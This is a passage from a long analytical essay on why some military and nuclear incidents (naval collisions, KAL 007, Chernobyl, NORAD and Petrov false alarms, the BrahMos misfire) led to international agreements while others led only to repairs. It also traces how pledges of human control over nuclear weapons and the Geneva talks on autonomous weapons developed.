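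A dispute over missile defence probably weakened their interest. A joint statement republished by the Acronym Institute had linked the exchange of warning data to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States left that treaty in 2002, against Russia's wishes. But the evidence that the dispute blocked the centre is circumstantial. The 2008 cable records no argument about missile defence, and Bavykin said it was important to have the centre working soon.

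The Year 2000 bug may have led to shared missile warning when the 1995 alarm had not because it had a fixed deadline, 1 January 2000. Governments could keep delaying the Moscow centre for more legal talks. They could also discuss the bug without embarrassment, since programmers everywhere had taken the same shortcut.

The two centres also differed in other ways that may matter as much. The Colorado centre needed no new building, used only American data and lasted a few weeks, while the Moscow centre required construction, Russian data and a ten-year commitment. Such an ambitious plan might have stalled even if a computer bug had prompted it, and a simpler centre might have opened soon after the 1995 alarm if anyone had proposed one. The two efforts were also connected, because the Colorado centre was a temporary version of an idea that the alarm had helped to promote.

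Russia has since rebuilt part of its own system. As of January 2026 it had perhaps four working satellites of a new type, according to *Early warning*, a page on Podvig's website. They should be able to watch every likely launch area continuously, though reliable detection would probably require ten satellites.

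## Why do some incidents lead to agreements and others only to repairs?

The false alarms of 1979 to 1995 led to repairs at NORAD and to plans for a warning centre in Moscow that never opened. At most, they contributed to agreements that also had other causes. Over roughly the same period, governments reached agreements after warships collided, after a Soviet fighter shot down an airliner and after a nuclear reactor exploded. Unlike the false alarms, these incidents all killed people. They also exposed dangers that no government could remove by repairing its own equipment.

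### Collisions at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely to gather intelligence and get in each other's way. On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer scraped the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan, and another Soviet ship hit the *Walker* the next day. The official history republished by FAS describes ships bumping one another, aircraft passing very close, and threatening movements by both sides.

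The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. That month a Soviet destroyer collided with the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean, and two Soviet sailors died. The collision may have influenced the decision, though the Soviet navy was also growing quickly and had more ships to lose. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, William D. Smith mentions other incidents involving destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971, and says it was by then "obvious something had to be done".

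The negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions, one in Moscow in late 1971 and one in Washington the following May. Smith credits the naval staffs for this speed, because they treated the talks as a practical discussion and kept them away from political attention. Secretary of the Navy John Warner, who later co-sponsored the crisis centres as a senator, signed the agreement with Admiral Sergei Gorshkov on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's summit in Moscow.

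The Incidents at Sea Agreement requires captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations, avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic and keep a safe distance from any ship they are watching. They may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships. The agreement does not limit the number of ships or where they may sail. Each government warns of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft, and reports incidents through its naval attachés. Officers from the two navies meet every year to review complaints.

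The collisions meet the five tests better than any of the false alarms. Both navies had experienced them, the American proposal came ten months after the *Walker* incidents, and the rules prohibit the behaviour that caused the collisions. The summit helps explain why the two governments signed when they did, but not why the talks began.

Violations are also easy to notice, because the other ship is usually close enough to film them. In June 2016 Russian television showed the American destroyer *Gravely* passing in front of a Russian frigate and accused it of breaking an international collision rule, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2016). Two months earlier, Russian attack aircraft had flown low over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* uses that episode to argue for updating the agreement.

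The agreement gave the navies a routine way to complain, even when relations were bad. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) describes alleged violations in the Barents Sea in the spring of 1980, just after the invasion of Afghanistan and just before the second series of NORAD alarms. There was no such forum for complaints about computers. The agreement did not end dangerous behaviour, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. Eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the list in the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

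### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul strayed hundreds of kilometres off course and into Soviet airspace. A Soviet fighter shot it down near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov's false alarm occurred less than four weeks later. Moscow kept the alarm secret for a decade, but the disappearance of an airliner was bound to become public within a day.

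The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, held an emergency session of its council two weeks after the shooting. The following spring its members met in Montreal to amend the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation. In its report on ratifying the amendment, the French Senate said the text came from a French and Austrian proposal inspired by the shooting.

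The amendment, Article 3 bis, requires governments to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. If they intercept one, they must not endanger the people on board. NZPA-Reuter's *Ban on shooting at civil planes approved* reported that the vote on 10 May 1984 was unanimous and that the Soviet delegation joined in the applause.

Moscow could vote for the amendment because it did not have to accept blame. ICAO's council had condemned the shooting in a separate resolution that March. The amendment named no culprit, applied to everyone, and confirmed that a government may order a straying aircraft to land.

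The amendment took much longer to become binding. It needed 102 ratifications but had only 75 by October 1994, according to the Bundestag's *Drucksache 13/2044*. LegaCarta's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* gives its entry into force as 1 October 1998, more than 14 years after the vote.

A smaller agreement dealt more directly with the cause. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic control centres around the North Pacific, so that controllers could ask each other about a lost aircraft before anyone sent up a fighter. Reagan also made a unilateral repair by promising to let civilian aircraft use GPS, the American satellite navigation system, once it was ready.

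The number of deaths does not explain why the amendment came in 1984. Israel shot down a Libyan airliner in 1973, killing 108 people, and ICAO condemned the attack but did not change the treaty. In the Korean case, a superpower shot down the plane, the passengers came from many countries, and there was a Western campaign to keep the incident on the agenda. The new rule did not stop an American cruiser from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

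### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Neighbouring countries lost time they could have used to test food and warn people.

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance after them (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The notification convention requires governments to promptly tell the agency and the countries at risk about any accident that may send dangerous radiation across a border. It entered into force a month after its adoption and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of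 a Nuclear Accident*.

The drafters could work this fast partly because they had earlier guidelines to build on. After an American reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979, experts at the agency wrote voluntary guidelines on the same two subjects, which it published in 1984 and 1985. Chernobyl prompted states to turn those guidelines into treaties. The 1988 agreement on missile launches similarly drew on the START draft.

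Three Mile Island resembles a near miss because little radiation escaped, and the response was mainly domestic. A presidential commission criticised the regulation of American nuclear power, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents* lists poor training and poor knowledge of earlier incidents among the causes. Operators at a plant in Ohio had faced a similar stuck valve 18 months earlier, but nobody had effectively passed on the lesson.

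Even after the worst reactor accident in history, governments did not accept a wider duty to report accidents with weapons. The notification convention requires them to report accidents at civilian and military reactors, but not accidents with weapons. For other nuclear accidents, Article 3 of the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) says only that governments "may notify". The five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. A year later, Washington and Moscow also left false alarms off the list of messages that their crisis centres had to send.

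### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which landed at Mian Channu in Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) notes that no nuclear-armed country's cruise missile had ever before landed in another nuclear-armed country.

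The two armies had a hotline but did not use it, and Pakistani officials complained that India had said nothing for more than 24 hours. On 11 March the Indian defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). In August the Indian Air Force instead blamed three officers who had not followed procedure, and the government dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022). In Pakistan, Kazmi cites later Indian disclosures to the Delhi High Court to argue that the launch was either careless or deliberate and should not count as an accident.

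Analysts called for a new agreement. An obvious model was the 2005 pact under which India and Pakistan give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. The pact leaves out cruise missiles because India rejected a Pakistani proposal to include them, according to the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank. Two years after the accident, the governments had not extended the pact to cruise missiles.

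The proposal did not fit the accident well, since nobody can give three days' notice of an accidental launch. A duty to report such a launch within minutes would have been more useful. A 2007 agreement between the two countries requires immediate notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, but India says the BrahMos is a conventional missile.

The Stimson Center gives two explanations for the lack of an agreement. First, the accident never became a crisis. A ceasefire was holding, both armies were busy on other borders, and Pakistan's military quickly said that the missile was unarmed. Second, India preferred to fix the problem alone, by punishing its officers and reviewing its procedures. Negotiating would have seemed to concede that Pakistan's criticism was right, and including the BrahMos in a pact designed for nuclear missiles would have weakened India's claim that the missile is conventional.

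American officials had similar reasons in November 1979, when they repaired NORAD's computers and refused to give Brezhnev an admission he could use. By contrast, India and Pakistan agreed to announce large military exercises near the border after several crises in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Pakistan's restraint in 2022 was sensible and may have prevented a war, but it left both governments with little reason to negotiate.

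### Why a lucky escape can be reassuring

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, have found that people often treat a near miss as good news. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to judge a project manager. Each participant learned that the manager's decisions had ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss that only luck had kept from becoming a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one who had failed.

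In further studies, participants who knew of an earlier near miss chose the riskier of two courses of action more often than those who did not. Those who knew felt less at risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from reasoning, so one can change without the other.

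It can be rational to be reassured when officers catch a false alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system is equally likely to be good or bad, and that officers catch 99 percent of dangerous false alarms in a good system and 90 percent in a bad one. The chance of missing the next alarm is then 5.5 percent. If officers catch five in a row, the probability that the system is good rises from 50 to about 62 percent, and the chance of missing the next alarm falls to about 4.4 percent. Five successes should reassure people slightly, but far less than the phrase "no chance", which Brown used in June 1980, would suggest.

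Experts, like other people, seem to mistake a lucky escape for evidence of safety. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes a 2011 study in which members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters decided how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, people whose homes had escaped a flood by luck bought less, and some bought none. People who had escaped an earlier hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate before the next one.

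How a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with stories about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when the near miss seemed to be a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when it seemed to be a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and says that almost any near miss can be interpreted either way. Evidence of harm, or of how nearly harm occurred, pushes people towards the vulnerable interpretation.

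Personality also matters. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of safety or danger. The scores helped predict how the same people would respond to a fictional disaster.

Officials disagreed about the November 1979 alarm. It reassured Brown, but Shulman found his colleagues' complacency disturbing. Perry later asked about a computer failure during a Middle East war, a scenario that makes a harmless alarm look like one that almost caused a disaster.

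These experiments are only a rough guide to how governments behave. Participants made decisions about insurance or a storm alone, while a treaty needs dozens of officials in two capitals. The experiments also define a near miss as an escape by chance. Brown could fairly reply that the officers at NORAD had not been lucky, because they had checked the sensors as required. Whether the experiments apply to those alarms depends on how much the safe outcome was due to the officers' checks and how much to the luck of the alarm occurring on a quiet morning.

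### Repairs, lessons and attention

Scott Sagan studied American nuclear accidents and false alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that military organisations learn poorly from them. The causes are often ambiguous, so officials can choose an explanation that suits them, as with the wrong-tape story of 1979. Operators hide mistakes because they expect punishment, and commanders protect the reputation of their service. Secrecy keeps the lessons from other units that need them.

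Chatham House, a British research institute, also argues that secrecy about nuclear incidents prevents accountability and learning. It gives the United States some credit for openness. For instance, the Air Force changed its handling rules and began putting placards on stored weapons after its 2007 mishap with nuclear-tipped missiles.

The political scientist Joseph Nye would have called those placards simple learning. In a 1987 article on nuclear learning between the superpowers, he distinguished simple learning, in which people find better means to the same goal, from complex learning, in which they reconsider the goal itself. NORAD's error checks and test centre were also simple learning. Complex learning would have meant asking whether the United States should keep an option that required a decision within minutes. A few officials, such as Odom, did ask, but the option stayed in the war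 plan.

Nye also thought agreements could help governments learn, by putting officials in regular contact and giving them shared information. The annual naval meetings fit this idea well. If he was right, some of the cooperation people attribute to an incident may come from the agreement that followed it.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the public policy scholar Thomas Birkland explains why politicians notice some events and not others. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. The downing of the Korean airliner and the Chernobyl accident fit this definition closely, but the Petrov alarm does not, because it was kept secret.

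The NORAD alarms meet most of Birkland's conditions, since newspapers reported them quickly. But he also found that public attention produces policy only when organised groups are ready to use that attention. In 1979 nobody had a draft agreement on computer errors ready. The aviation lawyers and nuclear safety experts of the 1980s belonged to permanent international bodies that could call a meeting and draft a text.

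### The cases side by side

| Case | Known to both sides | Deaths | Recurrence | Clear cause | Cheap shared remedy | Compliance easy to see | New agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval incidents, 1967–1971 | Yes | Few | Frequent | Yes | Yes, rules for captains | Yes | 1972 |
| Korean airliner, 1983 | Yes | 269 | Occasional | Disputed at first | Yes, a ban and better contact | Yes, after a shooting | 1984 and 1985 |
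| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, after two days | About 30 in the first months, more later | Rare | Yes for the late warning | Yes, prompt notice | Fairly, since radiation is detectable abroad | Two in 1986 |
| American false alarms, 1979–1980 | Yes, within days or weeks | None | Several within a year | Partly | No, mostly American repairs | No | None directly |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | No | None | Little known | Probably | No, mostly Soviet repairs | No | None |
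| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yes | None | No close repeat known | Yes, a lost notice | Yes, but the centre grew complicated | Partly | Influenced those of 1998 and 2000 |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Yes | None | None known | Disputed | Yes, faster use of a hotline | Yes | None by March 2024 |

An incident had to become public to influence a joint agreement, but publicity was not enough, since the NORAD alarms and the Indian missile were public and did not influence one. Deaths seem to have mattered most for how quickly states reached an agreement. Chernobyl led to two conventions in five months, whereas the naval talks, which followed incidents that killed few people, took more than four years from the first proposal to the signing.

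Whether an incident leads to an agreement probably depends largely on whether the remedy requires another country's cooperation. Two captains have to follow the same rules to avoid a collision, and a country downwind of a reactor depends on its neighbour for a warning, but NORAD could replace the faulty chip behind its 1980 false alarms on its own. A false alarm creates a shared problem mainly when the other side's actions caused the confusion, as with the Norwegian rocket launch in 1995, or when the other side's forces may react to the alert. Negotiators eventually wrote rules on launch notices to prevent such confusion, but the risk of the other side reacting to an alert has received much less attention.

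Of the four routes from an alarm to an agreement, a complaint by the other government looks strongest in these cases, provided it comes with a proposal both sides can accept. In 1968 the Americans offered talks on rules that would also bind their own captains, but Brezhnev made no such offer when he complained in 1979. Public pressure helped after the airliner incident and Chernobyl, but after the NORAD alarms it led to a Senate investigation and domestic repairs. There is less evidence that leaders' fear produced agreements, since naval officers, aviation officials and nuclear experts did most of the work on them. Advocates can revive an existing idea by citing a past incident, as American officials did with the Norwegian rocket, but they seem to have had little success in creating new ones.

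These judgements rest on seven cases, far too few to separate the causes. The six features could combine in 64 ways even if each could only be present or absent. The successes are also in the table because they are famous, partly as a result of the agreements that followed. Adding the Libyan airliner shot down in 1973 and the Iranian one shot down in 1988 would make deaths look less important. A fairer test would begin with every known collision, airliner shooting, reactor accident and false alarm, then check which had led to agreements. Historians could probably compile such a list for airliners, but not yet for false alarms, because governments still keep many of the records secret.

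## Where did today's pledges of human control over weapons come from?

Since 2022, governments have made several joint pledges that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have also spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human action. Negotiators on autonomous weapons could cite accidents in which automated air defences killed people by mistake, while the officials who wrote the nuclear pledges had only near misses to cite, most of them about 40 years old.

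### Four promises about nuclear launch

The first joint pledge appeared in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three countries promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons, and described this control as long-standing policy.

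The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, had already recommended in March 2021 that the United States publicly declare that only people may authorise a nuclear strike, and press Russia and China to do the same. By July 2022 the United States, Britain and France also wanted to present themselves as the careful nuclear powers, and a list of responsible practices let them do so. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and a joint statement published by the UK government called on Moscow to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric".

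China took longer to agree. In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text with almost the same wording as the 2022 paper, but China did not sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

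Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the Lima statement came about because the two countries led the world in AI and human control was "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He said nobody feared that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. China had resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, so American officials needed a subject on which Beijing could agree while giving up almost nothing. The accidents agreement of 1971 had served a similar purpose when the missile talks were going slowly.

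A year later, the UN General Assembly went further in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanding that people keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urged the nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems will not independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution quotes the 2022 promise as the policy of only France and Britain, although the United States had signed the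 same paper.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most recent pledge public in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026. He said Presidents Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on AI in military decisions during their meeting in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a drone to pick its own targets in a small operation.

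Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports similar words from the Chinese account of the September summit between the two presidents, which also produced a channel for AI incidents. So Bessent probably did not invent the understanding, but his two versions leave its scope unclear.

The four pledges differ in how much they would have done about the false alarms of the Cold War.

| Pledge | What people must control | Form | Would it cover the faulty chip of June 1980? |
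|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision | Working paper | Probably, since warnings inform the decision |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by two presidents | No |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Non-binding resolution | Probably, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it |
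| United States and China, 2026 | "Any" military decisions, or only "major" operations | Spoken, as reported by Bessent | Unclear |

The warning systems that failed in 1979, 1980 and 1983 supplied information to people and had no power to make decisions. If a computer wrongly reported 200 missiles and a president with five minutes to think ordered a launch, both governments would still have complied with the wording of the 2024 promise. The 2022 wording is better because it also covers the steps before the decision. China may have preferred the shorter version partly for this reason, though Beijing has not said so.

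### Petrov as an argument

None of these pledges looks like a response to a particular false alarm. The 2025 resolution lists malfunctions, misleading outputs, people's tendency to trust machines and shorter response times. All of these played some part in the alarms of 1979 to 1983, but the resolution mentions no past incident. As with Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, this match is only weak evidence that the earlier alarms influenced the wording.

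American legislators were also responding more to the prospect of new technology than to past false alarms. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to forbid federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. They presented it as a way to put existing Pentagon policy into law before the technology advanced further. The bill did not pass, but the defence authorisation law for 2025 contains a milder policy statement that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

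Outside government, advocates often cite the old alarms. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Petrov a posthumous award in 2018. Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, said at the time that an accidental nuclear war might have started in 1983 without Petrov's wise decisions. Also in 2018, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, opened *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, with Petrov's story. He wrote that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it had been programmed to do. The reconstruction of the June 1980 alarms published in 2023 has AI in its title, although the equipment that failed was far simpler than anything now called AI.

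Petrov's story is a strong argument for human control, even if his superiors would have stopped a launch without him. He considered whether five missiles made sense as a first strike, which nobody had programmed the warning computer to do. But the story is also selective, because people remember an officer who overruled a mistaken machine and seldom ask how often officers have trusted one, or overruled a machine that was right.

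Old near misses have probably had more influence on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has little to do with automation. In 2014 Chatham House published a study of 13 cases in which nuclear weapons had nearly been used, including the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. Supporters of a ban cited such cases at a series of conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. The 122 states that adopted the treaty in 2017 warned in its preamble of a detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design", but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The near misses were one of several arguments for the treaty, and the effects of the bombs on people and the climate mattered more.

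The United Nations' day for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, 26 September, falls on the anniversary of the Petrov alarm by coincidence. The General Assembly chose the date because it had held a high-level meeting on disarmament on that day in 2013.

### A correct computer and a mistaken crew

The accidents with conventional weapons killed people, and investigators examined them in public. They support less simple conclusions than the Petrov story.

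On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* had the Navy's most advanced combat system, Aegis, which tracked aircraft and helped the crew aim and fire missiles.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification signal. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards them and identified it as a fighter. One operator had also picked up a military signal, probably from another aircraft at the same airport. Fogarty thought that stress had led the crew to misinterpret the data to fit the attack they expected.

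A rule requiring a person to make the decision to fire would not have saved the airliner, because the captain did make that decision. Aegis had the correct information, but the crew needed a better way to read it, so the Navy's main responses were technical. It reviewed how Aegis displayed altitude and funded a long research programme on decisions under stress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability. The accident produced no new treaty on weapons. Article 3 bis, the aviation rule that might have covered it, had already been adopted but was not yet in force.

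### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot accidents are closer to what people fear from autonomous weapons. Patriot is an American air defence system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Missiles arrive so fast that its designers gave it an automatic mode, in which the computer identifies a target and fires unless the crew intervenes.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The computer had wrongly identified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the aircraft's identification signal was apparently not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the computer's classification. The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed he was under attack and fired at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

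On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None*, Scharre writes that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and they fired because the battery was in automatic mode. If his account is right, the officer took the last step before the launch without meaning to order an attack.

The Defense Science Board, a group of experts who advise the Pentagon, published a short account of the shootings in 2005. The board found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. The batteries engaged nine during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

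Those figures make some mistakes almost inevitable. Suppose every sortie passed a battery, which is too pessimistic, and the computer mistook only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. It would still make about four such mistakes. Of the 13 objects it reported as missiles, nine would be real and four would be friendly aircraft, so a crew that always trusted those reports would be wrong almost a third of the time. Cold War early-warning systems had a worse version of this problem. No real attack ever came, so every warning of one was false.

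The board recommended more oversight and control by operators, better identification of friendly aircraft and better sharing of data between batteries. These were changes to American equipment and training, much like those at NORAD after 1980. Britain investigated after an allied weapon killed two of its airmen, but it did not need a treaty to get the United States to act.

### What happened in Libya?

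In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that a drone might have attacked people on its own during fighting near Tripoli a year earlier. The panel said that drones and other weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys of retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and said that its makers had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

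The panel did not say that the Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that it had been in autonomous mode when it attacked, although newspapers reported the attack as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The phrase "remotely engaged" could even suggest that somebody was steering it. The manufacturer denied that the drone chose its own targets and said an operator had to approve each attack.

The Libyan case shows why incidents with autonomous weapons make poor evidence for diplomats. A Kargu-2 that an operator flies into a truck leaves the same wreckage as one that finds the truck by itself. Only its software or the operator's records could show which happened, and the side that used it has every reason to withhold both. The report gave campaigners an example they often quoted, but it led to no agreement, and the talks in Geneva had begun years earlier.

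### The Pentagon's directive

The American rule on autonomous weapons dates from 21 November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It was the first general American policy on the subject, although a 1987 law requires a human decision before certain missile defences open fire. The directive says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

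The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. It allows autonomous weapons if senior officials review them before development and again before the armed forces use them. It exempts from this review human-supervised defences, such as Patriot and Aegis, that protect a base or ship from attacks too fast for people to react to. The weapons behind the earlier accidents are therefore mostly exempt.

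Other parts of the directive read like lessons from Iraq. Its stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching a weapon's automatic functions on and off, all of which would have helped the crew that fired on the F/A-18.

Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive, and he has since used the Patriot shootings as a main example of how such weapons fail. The group is unlikely to have ignored them in 2012. But his books and papers came after the directive, which mentions no accident, and the Pentagon also needed a policy because it was buying more and more drones. The shootings probably influenced how the rules describe failure more than they influenced the decision to have rules.

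The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the standard of appropriate human judgement. The directive is an internal policy that a defence secretary can change, although a law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of any change. In February 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on military AI that took much the same approach. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The Patriot accidents are therefore linked to an international pledge, but only weakly and indirectly, through a national rule that other governments later found acceptable.

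### Thirteen years in Geneva

Two days before the Pentagon issued its directive, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. The group said such weapons did not yet exist and governments should act before they did. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons, agreed to discuss the subject. Formal expert talks began in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including the principle that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

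Support for going further grew outside those talks. The UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. But the convention makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block one.

The members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Most delegations backed Schialer's plan early in the week.

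By the end of the last night, the delegates had weakened the text in several steps. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article published by an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the changes. By Friday afternoon the "protocol", a binding addition to the convention, had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. It then became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still said that states would "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions.

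They adopted the result shortly before five on Saturday, 21 November. Experts now have until 2028 to draw up a text by consensus, and the members have not decided whether it will be binding. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) treats this as a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Both views are fair, because the talks will continue and aim to produce a text, but Russia and the United States can each still veto it.

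### What the main governments want

Russia was the most determined opponent. It held up the conference's agenda on the first day, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The United States prefers to let each country control its own weapons under the existing laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. The Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons. This approach is close to the American position of 2012 and 2023, which favoured national rules and careful testing, with no ban. Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding treaty. Britain did not join the 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, that called in October for a strict mandate to negotiate.

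China's position is further from that of the treaty's supporters than it sounds. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese paper of 2022 defined the "unacceptable" kind so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. The weapon had to be lethal, act without any human control, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and change its own behaviour in ways people did not expect. A military has little use for such a weapon, so China could accept the ban without giving up anything it wanted.

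Most states that want a treaty favour banning weapons that people cannot adequately control and restricting the rest. The restrictions could, for instance, limit the area a weapon may search for targets and the time it may spend searching.

### Past accidents or future ones?

According to Mills, more than 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and cited AI weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Their argument was based on the spread of these weapons and did not depend on any particular accident. Neither ABC News nor Løvold mentions a delegation citing a specific strike, from the 2026 war with Iran or any other. A delegation may have cited one behind closed doors, where much of the drafting took place, but a powerful example would have been more useful in public.

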